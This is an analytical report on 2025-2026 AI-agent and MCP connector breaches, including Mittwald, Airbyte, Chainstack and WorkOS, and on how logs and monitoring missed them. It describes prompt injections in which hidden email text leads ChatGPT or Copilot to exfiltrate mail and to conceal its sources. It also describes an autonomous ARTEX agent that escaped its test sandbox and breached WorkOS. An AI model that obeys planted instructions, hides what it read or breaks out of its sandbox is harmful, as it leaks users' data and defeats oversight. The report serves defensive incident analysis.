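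The security company Radware demonstrated an early example, ShadowLeak, in September 2025. An email with hidden text made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail account and visit a web address that contained what it had found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's computers might hold no trace of it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw in early August.

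Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), published in March, describes a way to leak data from the closed environment in which ChatGPT runs code. The environment blocked direct outbound requests but still allowed DNS queries, which look up the numerical address for a domain name. An attacker who controls a domain receives the queries for it, so data written into the queried name reaches the attacker. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February and that there is no evidence of malicious use.

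In September, Check Point Research reported a different flaw, which let one ChatGPT account reach another. OpenAI runs each user's code in a separate container, but the containers fetched software packages through a shared internal service. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), any container could attach text to an item in that service, and any other container could read it. An attacker could leave a command there, and the victim's session would carry it out during its next reply and write the result back. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session.

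The victim saw a normal answer. The only hint was a label beside it, which appeared after ChatGPT had already read the mail. OpenAI has shut down the shared service. Check Point adds that later activity originating from the same service led to the compromise of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so the weakness may have had effects beyond a demonstration.

Most recently, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported in November that a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of web content let chat data out despite Lockdown Mode's added restrictions. OpenAI has patched that too. Previews, name lookups and package downloads have legitimate uses, but each let data out in a way that the general ban on outbound traffic did not cover. OpenAI has a good record of fixing such flaws, but anyone who connects a mailbox to such an assistant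 should expect more of these routes to exist.

### What the ordinary logs would show

A company investigating one of these attacks would start with the records it already keeps. The entries below are based on how data moved in each case. For ChatGPT, they describe the September flaw.

| Log | EchoLeak | False Sentry report | ChatGPT's shared service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | A text message from an outside sender | Nothing | At most, ChatGPT reading a mailbox it has permission to read |
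| Identity | Dana's normal login | The developer's normal login and tokens | The user's normal login and an existing Gmail connection |
| Network | An image request to a Microsoft address | Connections to Sentry, to npm and perhaps to an unfamiliar server | Encrypted traffic to ChatGPT |
| Endpoint (the user's computer) | Outlook or Teams displaying an answer | A coding agent installing a package | A browser with ChatGPT open |

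Monitoring tools mostly check whether an account has permission for an action and whether the action is unusual for that account. Nearly everything in the table passes both checks. Zerberos Blog, written from an incident investigator's viewpoint, notes that in the Sentry case the agent used the developer's login and machine during the developer's working hours. Tenet calls such a sequence an "Authorized Intent Chain". It is a breach because an outsider chose the action rather than the account's owner, and none of these four logs has a field that records who chose it.

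EchoLeak defeated two filters, but this would not raise an alarm. A filter that fails to detect an attack treats it as normal text and reports nothing.

Tenet's tests do not establish its further claim that the attack is invisible to every security control. They used Tenet's own package, so they can't show how a detection tool would respond to one that copied cloud keys and sent them to an unknown server. That would leave traces on the endpoint and the network, and a company that allows only reviewed packages would have blocked the installation. But developers and their agents install new packages all the time, so if each one raised an alert, people would soon ignore the alerts.

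Someone could recognise each attack by joining records that are usually separate. For Dana's answer, they would need her question, the list of items Copilot retrieved, and the raw answer, including the image address. Together, these would show an outside email in Copilot's context and internal details in an outgoing address. Neither alone is strong evidence of an attack, since much of Dana's work involves outside email. Microsoft was the party in a position to hold all three records.

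The developer's company is better placed to investigate, because the coding agent's transcript, if the company keeps it, contains the developer's request, the false report and the command, in that order. An investigator could see at once that the command came from the report. The blind spot is mainly that nobody collects these transcripts or compares them with the endpoint log.

An assistant's own account of its sources cannot replace a record of data access. The EchoLeak email contained instructions for Copilot not to mention it, so any list of sources in the answer would have omitted the email. Reddy and Gujral classify this step as a logging failure. A reliable record has to come from the software that retrieves the data, which the email's instructions cannot control.

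Even a perfect record would not have stopped the data from leaving, because the image request goes out as soon as the answer appears on Dana's screen, and a malicious package can copy a developer's keys within seconds of installation. The company could use the record afterward to identify which documents had leaked and which keys to replace. Preventing the loss requires checking the image address before the window requests it, or the command before the agent runs it.

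## Mittwald and Airbyte: customers' credentials read through connectors

In the attacks on Copilot and the coding agents, an outsider had to get a language model to act on planted text. An attacker who finds a flaw in a connector's software doesn't need the model, because the connector already holds the credentials it uses to act for its users. A company that runs one connector for all its customers gathers many customers' credentials in one place.

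In autumn 2026, attackers read customers' credentials through connectors at two companies. Mittwald, a German hosting company used mainly by web agencies, discovered on 4 November that an attacker had read customers' session tokens through its MCP server. Airbyte, whose service copies data between other companies' systems, found on 16 November that an attacker was reading the logins its customers had stored with it. Most of the public information about each breach comes from the company itself.

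The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reported in October that a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its users.

### Why Mittwald's server held customers' tokens

Mittwald's customers manage their websites, databases and mailboxes in a control panel called mStudio. Mittwald's *MCP Integration* describes the MCP server as a way to do the same work by asking Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot, for example, to create a project with WordPress, a database and daily backups. Mittwald advertised "safe, auditable tool calls" on its product page.

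Customers connect an assistant through MCP's usual browser sign-in. According to Mittwald's setup guide, the access token lasts about an hour. The assistant may also receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens, so the customer can stay connected for days without logging in again.

According to Mittwald's public notes on the server's code, the MCP server carries out each request by running Mittwald's command-line program with the user's access token. Working tokens for everyone who used the service therefore passed through the server. The notes don't explain how the attacker read them, and Mittwald had not described the flaw by mid-November. Martin (2026) adds in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it is unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's code or in the open-source MCP libraries. If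 it was in a library, other companies' servers may have the same flaw.

### From the first test to the shutdown

*Mittwald* (Cornelißen, 2026) and *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) both give the timeline that Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published on 7 November.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tests the flaw in the MCP server |
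| From 23 October | The attacker registers test accounts, uses the platform like an ordinary customer and tries some simple attacks |
| 27 October | The attacker registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, locks the attacker's first account and turns off the MCP server |
| 5 November | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attacker, disables mStudio logins and SSH (remote command-line access), and brings in forensic experts |
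| 6 November | Mittwald has examined 56 compromised projects and the MCP server, and its scans find no others |
| 7 November | Mittwald restores mStudio and SSH |

The attacker went unnoticed for eight days after the exploit and for two weeks after the first test. Meyer said the attacker had disguised the attempts and created diversions. The preparation would have been hard to catch anyway, because anyone can open an account with a hosting company, and an attacker trying out its features looks like a new customer.

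The attacker's activity in the eight days after 27 October should have been easier to spot, because one person was now acting as several customers. But the metrics described in Mittwald's notes on the server would not have revealed this. They count tool calls by tool and by success or failure, with no field for the user, so calls made with a stolen token are counted together with the customer's own. Mittwald must have had other logs, since it could later tell individual customers what the attacker had done in their projects. If the attacker used the tokens from outside, a log that paired each token with a network address might have shown one unfamiliar address being used for many accounts, but a person or program would still have had to look for that pattern.

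### What a stolen token opens

A website issues a session token after a customer enters the password and any second factor, such as a code from a phone. Cyberdine Systems' *Mittwald gehackt* describes the token as a login that has already taken place. A thief who has the token doesn't have to log in, so a strong password and a second factor don't keep the thief out.

Suppose Dana's wholesaler pays a web agency to run its website, and the agency keeps the sites of 20 clients at Mittwald. Jonas, a developer at the agency, connects Claude to mStudio to check the backups of one site. The attacker reads his token and can now open all 20 projects, because the token carries Jonas's rights. The wholesaler has never used the MCP server and may not even know that Mittwald hosts its site. Mittwald gave agencies template letters for notifying their own clients, which suggests that it expected many cases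 like this.

According to the guide for customers, a compromised token would have limited impact. Tokens lasted only an hour, and scopes were supposed to restrict what each one allowed, but neither feature seems to have helped much. The short lifetime limits the damage from a single theft, but an attacker who can come back for eight days can presumably collect new tokens whenever customers use the server. The default scopes in the guide only permit reading, yet Mittwald later told customers, according to David, that a stolen token gave access to mStudio with the customer's own rights. Either the attacker took a different kind of token from the one in the guide, or the scopes restricted less than customers had reason to think.

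Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys (credentials for programs) as a precaution. This stopped further use of stolen tokens, but an attacker who had already been inside a project may have added their own SSH key or copied the database password from the website's configuration. Mittwald therefore told customers who had used the server after 27 October to assume a compromise, delete any SSH users they didn't recognise, and replace the credentials stored in their projects for databases, mail and outside services.

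### The attack of 12 November

During the night before 12 November, attackers got in a different way, through a flaw in Mittwald's company website. Mittwald took the website offline and again shut down mStudio and SSH. It reported that the attackers had not accessed its internal systems. By the afternoon of 13 November, it had restored everything except the MCP server. The stolen tokens and the 56 projects were involved only in the earlier breach.

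Meyer promised a detailed report for the week of 9 November. Cornelißen noted on 13 November that it had not yet been published, and Mittwald does not appear to have published it since. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell why the tokens were readable or whether the theft on 27 October was the first to succeed.

### Airbyte: logins that have to work unattended

A company that uses Airbyte sets up a connector for each system it wants to copy data from or to. If Ruth wanted to copy each night's invoices to a separate reporting database, she would give Airbyte logins for the database and for the system that holds the invoices. Airbyte Cloud, the hosted version, would run the copying job (a sync) overnight, so it must keep her logins in a form it can use at any time. A database password may stay valid for years, whereas Mittwald's access tokens expired after about an hour.

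Tricot (2026), Airbyte's chief executive, reports in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* that one of the company's MCP servers had insufficient security controls and that the Connector Builder, a tool customers use to create and test connectors, could reach the company's internal network. Tricot does not describe either weakness in more detail. Airbyte had earlier disclosed, in a security update for version 0.62.2, a flaw that let a logged-in user break into the builder and could have exposed credentials that other users entered while testing. Because the builder handles whatever customers put into it, it should have had no path to internal systems.

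The attack ran through most of 16 November. All times are Pacific.

1. From 2:18 am the attacker probed the MCP server and the Connector Builder. To Airbyte, this looked like regular user behaviour.
2. At 11:00 am the attacker got into the build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes Airbyte's software, and obtained the secrets stored there.
3. At 6:20 pm the attacker first read credentials.
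4. At 10:36 pm staff escalated the matter as a security incident.
5. By 4:45 am on 17 November, after revoking keys and closing one system after another, Airbyte had taken the whole Cloud service offline.

Escalation came 4 hours and 16 minutes after the first credential access. Mittwald's interval was eight days, but it is counted from when the attacker exploited the flaw. The closest equivalent starting point at Airbyte is no later than the theft of the pipeline's secrets, which happened more than eleven and a half hours before escalation. Airbyte took another six hours to shut everything down, and Tricot's timetable does not give the time of the last read.

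### The tampered images of 25 November

Airbyte restored most of its Cloud service on 19 and 20 November. Five days later, the attacker used other access stolen in the same incident to publish tampered Airbyte software on Docker Hub, a public library of container images (packaged programs). The first image, published at 7:02 am, was the connector that reads from PostgreSQL databases. Eight more connectors followed from 10:20, and the Airbyte platform itself from 10:35. The tampered images could send credentials to an outside server.

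Airbyte stopped downloads between 11:42 and 11:55 am and had replaced every tampered image by 1:40 pm. The first tampered image had been available for 4 hours and 40 minutes when Airbyte began blocking downloads. Airbyte also paused Cloud syncs for about five hours because some had run the altered connectors.

These images also put at risk the many companies that run open-source Airbyte on their own machines and have never stored a login in Airbyte Cloud. Airbyte presumably has no full list of who downloads its images, and it published an advisory for these users.

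Airbyte had revoked keys and identities on 17 November, so either a publishing credential survived the clean-up or the attacker obtained a new one. A company with an incomplete list of what an attacker took is likely to miss some of the credentials it needs to replace. Tricot writes that an outside investigation supports the conclusion that Airbyte fully contained the incident. That may well have been true by 30 November, when the investigations ended, but it was not true on the 19th.

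The attack on Cloud did not affect customers of Airbyte Flex, which handles data on the customer's own infrastructure. Tricot attributes this to complete isolation between the two. This is fairly good evidence that the isolation protected these customers, regardless of what Airbyte's monitoring could detect.

### Who has to be warned

After a theft of credentials, a company must decide which customers to contact. The two companies approached this differently.

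| | Mittwald | Airbyte |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | 56 compromised projects | About 20% of Cloud customers |
| What the figure includes | Projects in which investigators found the attacker's traces | Customers whose credentials the attacker read, and those for whom Airbyte couldn't rule it out |
| How it drew the line | By date, treating all data from 27 October as compromised | By evidence about customers' credentials |
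| Who received a warning | Customers who had used the MCP server | The 20% directly, and later all users as a precaution |

The figures can't be compared because Mittwald counts projects and Airbyte counts customers, and one agency at Mittwald may own dozens of projects. Mittwald's 56 is also best read as a minimum. Scans are good at finding changes an attacker made, such as a new SSH user, but an attacker who only reads files with a valid token changes nothing and may leave only an access log entry that looks like the customer's own visit. That is probably why Mittwald's advice covered everyone who had used the server since 27 October, not only the owners of the 56 projects.

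A rule based on a date is simple, and it errs on the side of caution if the date is right. Here the date is right only if the attacker's tests between 21 and 27 October failed, which Mittwald could know only from its logs.

Airbyte's figure shows how missing records enlarge the group of customers a company has to warn. An investigator can sort customers into those whose credentials the attacker read, those whose credentials were demonstrably not read, and those for whom the evidence is inconclusive. The company has to warn the first and third groups. A customer with no log entry belongs in the second group only if the log would have captured every read.

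In a hypothetical service with 1,000 customers, a program fetches each customer's login from a vault whenever that customer's sync is due. An attacker takes over the program's identity for four hours and reads the logins of 60 customers. During that time, ordinary syncs fetch the logins of 300 others.

- If the vault logs which login the program read and for which sync, the investigator finds 60 customers whose logins it read without a sync to explain it. The company warns 60.
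- If the vault logs which login but not why, the attacker's reads look the same as the normal ones. The company warns 360.
- If the vault logs only that the program connected, any login could be gone, and the company warns all 1,000.

The attacker took the same 60 logins in both cases, but when everybody is warned, another 940 companies replace passwords and search their systems for an intruder who was never there. The 60 companies whose logins were taken also can't tell from a general warning how urgent their case is.

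Airbyte had enough evidence to leave about 80% of Cloud customers out of its direct warnings, but Tricot does not say how many of the remaining 20% were confirmed cases and how many were only possible ones. Airbyte also reviewed the evidence twice. After a first report on 17 November, it contacted customers by email and telephone. After another on 19 November, it contacted affected customers and advised all users to replace their credentials. The general advice was sensible, and it suggests that Airbyte did not want anyone to rely too heavily on being outside the 20%.

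Two other breaches that autumn were at opposite extremes in how easily the people affected could be identified. Defang (2026), which runs a service for deploying software, reported that an attacker had downloaded a copy of its main database on 12 November. The copy contained every account, so Defang wrote to every affected user and didn't need to know who had read which row. At Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, attackers obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces of Notion, a maker of note-taking software. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that most of the transcripts could not be attributed to anyone. Even a complete list of stolen transcripts is of little use for warning people if nobody can tell whose they are.

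### What "no evidence" covers

Both companies' reassurances cover less than they seem to. Mittwald found no sign that anyone had published customer data, but an attacker can keep or sell data without publishing it. Cyberdine Systems reported on 6 November that some projects contained traces of someone retrieving files, databases or mailboxes. Mittwald told the affected customers individually.

Airbyte investigated with an outside forensic firm, IronGate Cybersecurity, and found no evidence that the attacker took the data its customers were copying. But anyone who has Ruth's database password can connect to her database directly, and Airbyte's logs would not record it. Tricot warns that a stolen credential works until the customer revokes it, and asks affected customers to search their own access logs from 16 November for the technical signs of the attacker that Airbyte supplied.

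So the customers have to finish the damage estimate. In the wholesaler's database log, a thief using that password appears as `airbyte` reading the invoices table, which `airbyte` does every night. An unfamiliar network address or an unusual hour might reveal the thief. If the log doesn't record addresses, or if the wholesaler deletes its logs after a week, Ruth will never find out whether the invoices were stolen and has to assume they were.

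More logging would be the obvious remedy, but it can create another store of credentials. Cyberdine Systems' *DomainFactory-Angriff* describes a breach at DomainFactory, another German host, where an attacker obtained log files containing customers' passwords. DomainFactory said the passwords should never have been in the logs. The company learned of the break-in from the police two weeks after it happened. A useful log would identify the credential somebody read without recording the credential itself.

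### Whether AI ran the attacks

Both companies say the attackers used AI. Meyer's evidence is the speed recorded in Mittwald's logs, where "in some cases, only seconds passed between steps" that would take a person much longer. Martin asked Mittwald how it had distinguished AI tools from conventional scripts, but the company did not immediately respond.

The timing suggests some kind of automation, but it can't show whether a language model was choosing the steps. A script written in advance also moves from step to step within seconds. The five minutes between registering an account and exploiting the flaw don't help distinguish the two either, because the attacker had tested the flaw six days earlier and had plenty of time to prepare.

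Airbyte's case is stronger. Tricot reports traces of an open-source attack framework, "most likely" ARTEX, and describes it as automating known techniques at high speed. Other investigators can check for a named tool, and Airbyte had initial evidence of it within a day. But Tricot isn't certain the tool was ARTEX, and identifying it doesn't show how much of the attack it ran by itself and how much a person directed. Its traces also do little to identify the attacker, since anyone can obtain an open-source tool.

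Other reports make the claims of AI assistance more plausible. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who steal access to AI models and use AI-assisted tools to work faster. AI assistance is therefore quite likely in both breaches, but there is direct evidence for it only at Airbyte, and at Mittwald it remains a guess. A company that has just lost its customers' credentials also has some incentive to describe the attacker as unusually capable.

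The attacker or the company that supplied the model holds the records that could settle how far a model ran the attack, such as its instructions and successive outputs. Neither victim needed those records to fix the problem. At Mittwald, an attacker's speed doesn't explain why the breach lasted eight days, and a person working by hand could have used the readable tokens just as well. Speed mattered more at Airbyte because software can copy a store of passwords in minutes. Even a response within four hours may come after the attacker has read everything useful.

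## Chainstack and WorkOS: internal tools that monitoring missed

Mittwald and Airbyte lost credentials through services they had built for customers. Companies also run dashboards, test servers and lookup pages meant only for their own staff, and often protect them less carefully. In late October 2026, outsiders reached customer data through such tools at Chainstack and WorkOS. Chainstack runs blockchain nodes, the computers that store and serve a blockchain's records, for other companies. WorkOS sells login, access-control and audit-log services to software makers.

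### Chainstack: from a test installation to production

Chainstack disclosed the intrusion on 3 November and added a technical account on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) gives the attacker's route:

1. On 26 October, the attacker logged in to a test installation of Grafana, a program that draws charts of how systems are running. Nobody had changed its default administrator password.
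2. Grafana can forward requests to other systems. The attacker used this function to reach services inside Chainstack's network.
3. One of these was an MCP server that required no login. It had administrator rights over the development cluster, a group of machines that software called Kubernetes manages as one.
4. The attacker later obtained machine identities, which are credentials that programs use with one another, and reached parts of production on 29 October.
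5. A VPN key opened a route to the database network, where the attacker queried the database of customer accounts.

Chainstack blocked these routes on 31 October, five days after the first login. Neither EconoTimes nor NewsBTC's *Chainstack Traces Customer Data Breach to Exposed Admin Tools* (2026) reports what alerted the company. If an alarm went off in the development environment, it didn't lead anyone to stop the attacker in the three days before they reached production.

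Chainstack found no sign that the attacker had exploited a software flaw, so installing updates sooner would not have helped. The MCP server was probably the most damaging link in the attack. An administrator of a Kubernetes cluster can do anything in it, including reading the secrets that programs keep there, and this may be how the attacker got the machine identities. An ordinary administration page with no login would have been about as dangerous, but an MCP server describes its own tools, so an attacker's agent can start using it without documentation.

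The attacker's identity would have been lost from the logs along the way, as Dana's name was behind `agent-reader`. Kubernetes would have logged the MCP server's account, and the production systems a machine identity. The MCP server didn't check who was calling, so its log could have held little more than Grafana's network address.

The database held names, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords). Chainstack found no evidence that the attacker read customers' node credentials, but it treats them as exposed because the attacker reached the systems that store them. According to NewsBTC, when a customer replaces these credentials, the old ones keep working alongside the new ones until the customer completes the replacement. There is no time limit, so a customer who stops halfway leaves any stolen copy usable.

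Default passwords like Chainstack's are not rare. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz tested 3,074 gateways that route requests to AI providers and found that 294 accepted the example administrator key.

### WorkOS: a sales tool open to the internet

WorkOS's sales staff looked up customers in an internal application that combined data from the company's support and communication systems with data from its customer relationship management (CRM) system, which holds contacts and account histories. According to WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, the exposed data included phone numbers, product usage, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations. WorkOS found no evidence of access to its production services.

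The first confirmed access was on 25 October. On 30 October, the outsider retrieved records in bulk. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system that day, and staff traced a surge of CRM queries to the sales tool, but the bulk retrieval had already ended. WorkOS then took the tool off the public internet and replaced or revoked the credentials for the connected services.

WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, dated 6 November, lists four gaps. The last column gives what closing each gap alone would probably have changed.

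| Gap | What WorkOS found | Likely effect of closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure | Anyone on the internet could send requests to the tool | The outsider could not have reached it directly |
| Weak credential | The live tool accepted a predictable credential meant for local development | The outsider could have reached it but not logged in this way |
| No rate limit | The tool answered rapid requests without slowing them | The bulk retrieval would have taken longer |
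| Late detection | Monitoring did not catch the activity soon enough | WorkOS could have closed the tool earlier, perhaps before the bulk retrieval |

WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger controls, but this one was still on the old platform.

The sales tool was an ordinary web application, and the breach didn't involve MCP. But a tool that combines several sources has the same weakness whether people or agents use it. Suppose Dana's wholesaler builds a customer-lookup tool for its AI assistant, drawing on invoices, support emails and staff chat. The tool needs access to all three systems, so anyone who can log in to it can read from all three, however well the company protects each one. The sources' own restrictions may not carry over to the tool. If it displays an excerpt from a private chat channel, anyone who can use the tool can read that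 excerpt, even if they aren't a member of the channel.

The combination is also more useful to a fraudster than a list of email addresses. WorkOS warns that details from earlier conversations can make a fraudulent request look legitimate.

### ARTEX and the researcher's agent

Both breaches also involved ARTEX, the attack framework that Airbyte's chief executive named as the likely tool there. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) describes it as an open-source platform whose agents use an outside language model to carry out an intrusion with little human direction. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

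The FBI reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. It also finds that ARTEX is especially effective against systems that receive less security attention, such as employee applications, sales-support systems and legacy services. WorkOS's tool fits all three descriptions.

On 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. According to *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says these frameworks let attackers work faster and try more targets, but don't change their techniques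 or the weaknesses they look for. Chainstack's case is consistent with this, since default passwords and open servers are old weaknesses.

A security researcher accidentally caused the WorkOS breach while running cybersecurity benchmark tests with ARTEX. The agent left its isolated test environment and got into WorkOS's tool. WorkOS had discussed the breach in its first post, on 2 November, alongside reports of real attacks by AI agents. The researcher contacted the company after that post and accepted responsibility.

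The evidence for this is fairly good, because WorkOS and an independent forensics firm matched request details and timestamps from the researcher against WorkOS's logs. But WorkOS can't confirm from the logs that the researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody, so it has to rely on the researcher's word. The researcher also came forward only after WorkOS had published its first post, at least nine days after the agent's first access, so until then the researcher had either not noticed where the agent had gone or noticed and not reported it.

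Chainstack is highly confident that its attacker used ARTEX, but as at Airbyte, knowing the tool does not identify the person who ran it. That person could be a thief or another researcher whose test went wrong. Customers would care a great deal which it was, and WorkOS needed the researcher's own records to settle that question.

### Why an inventory comes before logging

An administrator can turn on logging only for systems they know about. A forgotten system sends nothing to the central log, so it looks the same there as a system where nothing happened.

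Suppose the wholesaler collects logs from 12 internal tools. A contractor sets up a thirteenth, an MCP server for a demonstration, gives it the shared `agent-reader` login and leaves it running. Better monitoring of the 12 tools won't reveal it. The invoice database logs the new server's queries, but under the same account as queries from the company's regular MCP server.

A list of names would not be enough. WorkOS presumably knew that its sales tool existed, because staff used it. An entry such as "customer lookup, old platform" would have given no hint of the danger. A useful entry also answers these questions:

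- Who owns the tool and can turn it off?
- From where can someone reach it, and which credentials does it accept?
- Which credentials does it hold, and what do they open?
- Where do its logs go, and who receives its alerts?

For Chainstack's MCP server, the second and third answers would have been "no login required" and "the whole development cluster", which should have caused alarm even in a test environment. Knowing the owner matters most during an attack. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who may carry out containment measures, and to test them. Both CISA and the OpenClaw project recommend sending logs to a separate system.

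Starting from the access that tools need is more reliable than asking staff to list their tools, because staff will leave out the ones everybody has forgotten. A CRM can usually list the applications connected to it, and Kubernetes can list the accounts with administrator rights, so each entry leads back to a tool. This works badly when tools share an account, because the contractor's server would appear only as `agent-reader`. A company can also scan its own internet addresses from outside. A scan could have found WorkOS's exposed tool, but probably not an MCP server that the attacker reached through Grafana.

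Logging at the data source can partly make up for an incomplete inventory. WorkOS learned of the breach from unusually heavy use of the CRM, which was visible whether or not anyone knew about the sales tool. Staff still had to work out which tool was making the queries before they could close it. Even so, a company should not wait for a perfect inventory before it logs access to its most sensitive data.

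### What rate limits and volume alerts would have caught

A rate limit caps how many requests a caller can make in a given period and refuses the rest. A volume alert lets requests through but notifies staff when the count is unusually high. CISA recommends monitoring for bursts of activity, and the FBI notes that ARTEX produces a lot of noisy traffic. Responding to an alert in time is difficult.

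In an invented example, a sales tool holds 10,000 customer records, and a busy salesperson looks up 50 a day. An agent gets in and requests 20 records a second. An alert set at 100 lookups in an hour goes off after five seconds, but staff take four hours to respond, and the agent copies all the records in just over eight minutes. If the tool had also blocked lookups beyond 100 an hour, the agent would have copied at most 500 records before staff responded.

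So with an alert but no limit, the company would mostly have learned sooner that its data was gone. The hosting company Railway noticed an intruder fairly quickly on 20 October, about six and a half hours after the first exploit (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026). The attacker still obtained and decrypted customers' variables, the settings in which applications often keep passwords and keys, from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

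According to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), the FBI called in December for automatic containment of AI-driven attacks. Automatic containment is an easy choice for a sales tool, because a wrong shutdown only delays some staff for an hour. The decision is harder for a system that customers depend on, where a false alarm can cause an outage.

At WorkOS, a volume alert on the tool itself would very likely have caught the bulk retrieval on 30 October, and a rate limit would have reduced what the agent could take before someone responded. Both might have missed the first access on 25 October, which may have involved only a few requests. An alert for any use from an unfamiliar network address would have had a better chance of catching it, because only WorkOS's own staff should have been using the tool. That alert could have warned the company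 five days before the bulk retrieval.

An attacker who knows about the limits can also slow down. At 50 lookups a day, the agent in the example would look like another salesperson and would need 200 days to copy all the records. That delay helps the company, but it doesn't protect a particular customer, because someone who only wanted Harlow's history would need a single lookup.

Volume controls would have done less at Chainstack. The attacker logged in once with a valid password, which no limit would have stopped. If the attacker's agent then tried many internal addresses through Grafana, an alert on failed requests might have exposed it, but only if someone was watching a test installation. Counting database requests could have missed the theft, because a single query can return every customer account. An alert there would have to count the rows returned. Changing the default password,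 requiring a login on the MCP server, or keeping production credentials out of the development environment would have blocked the attacker earlier.

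## Counts of public MCP servers: open access and unannounced changes

In 2026, several researchers tried to inventory the MCP servers on the public internet and check what each offers to strangers. Most of the resulting percentages, some of them alarming, describe something narrower than they seem to. The scans also miss servers like Chainstack's, which needed no login but was inside the company's network.

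### Servers that answer strangers

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, gathered addresses of possible MCP servers from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and search engines that index exposed machines. In four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026, a program sent each address MCP's opening message, and 640 replied correctly, which confirmed them as MCP servers. Padilla then tested 414 of them with a tool called Corvus. For example, Corvus submitted database commands in search fields and gave internal addresses to tools that fetch web pages.

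Padilla checked the strongest results by hand and filed 68 of them as security advisories. In one case, a document-search tool passed a planted condition straight to its database and returned a much larger reply than usual. In another, Padilla pointed a page-fetching tool at an internal address from which machines in Amazon's cloud get credentials. The tool took 11.9 seconds to respond, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison address, which is good evidence that the server tried to reach the internal address. Padilla deliberately collected no data, so the test doesn't show whether the tool would have returned credentials.

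In the study, 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) had no OAuth, which MCP's authorization rules leave optional. Servers without OAuth don't necessarily expose private data, because they can require an API key or a fixed token instead, although Padilla often found such tokens to be predictable or empty. In the one round with a separate count, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call tools without a credential. Even those servers may hold nothing private. For example, a server that looks up public documentation doesn't need to identify its callers.

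Some open servers leak sensitive data. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live remote servers. About 41% had no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's internal CRM server that would have given anyone more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The team doesn't give the sample size, so the rate of such leaks can't be calculated.

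OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. Almost all had flaws in the feature that lets a new client register itself automatically. The team could test only these 119 from start to finish, out of 2,428 servers with OAuth, so they may not be typical.

Padilla's sample has a more serious bias. Servers that required a login at the opening message never reached the testing stage, so all 414 servers in the sample answered without one, and few of them are likely to use OAuth. The sample also leaves out local servers and those on private networks. Padilla worked alone, so nobody else checked the manual verification.

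On the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools for running commands on the host machine without a login. If the count is right, it is the most worrying number in the study. But it relies heavily on tool names and descriptions, such as `run_command`, and one server can offer many such tools.

Servers also disappear quickly. Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not answer three days later. Padilla sees this as a sign of short-lived experiments, though some servers may only have been temporarily offline. Only nine of the 41 servers rated critical had stopped answering. A server that exists for a few days is hard to investigate afterwards because its logs may well disappear with it.

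### What an outsider can learn about a remote server

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, sampled 179 servers from published directories. The sample included all 29 remote servers then in the official registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that lists and hosts MCP servers. The Smithery servers included 50 each from the most popular, the moderately popular and the little-used. Of the 76 servers that were reachable, 63 required a login, seven showed their tools to anyone, and six failed during the connection. Sohail dates the measurement to June 2025, about a year before Padilla's.

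The share of servers without any login was 9% in this study, 23% in Padilla's one round and 41% in the scan by Zhou and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from where the researchers looked. Smithery puts a login in front of the servers it hosts, and 53 of the 56 reachable ones required one. Only half of the 20 reachable servers from the official registry required a login. A search engine for exposed machines also finds servers that nobody meant to publish.

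Sohail divides what an outsider can learn into three stages:

| What the observer does | What they can learn | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the directory entry | The server's description, categories and connection type | Whether it still runs |
| Connects to the server | Its network, whether it uses encryption, and whether it requires a login | Anything behind the login |
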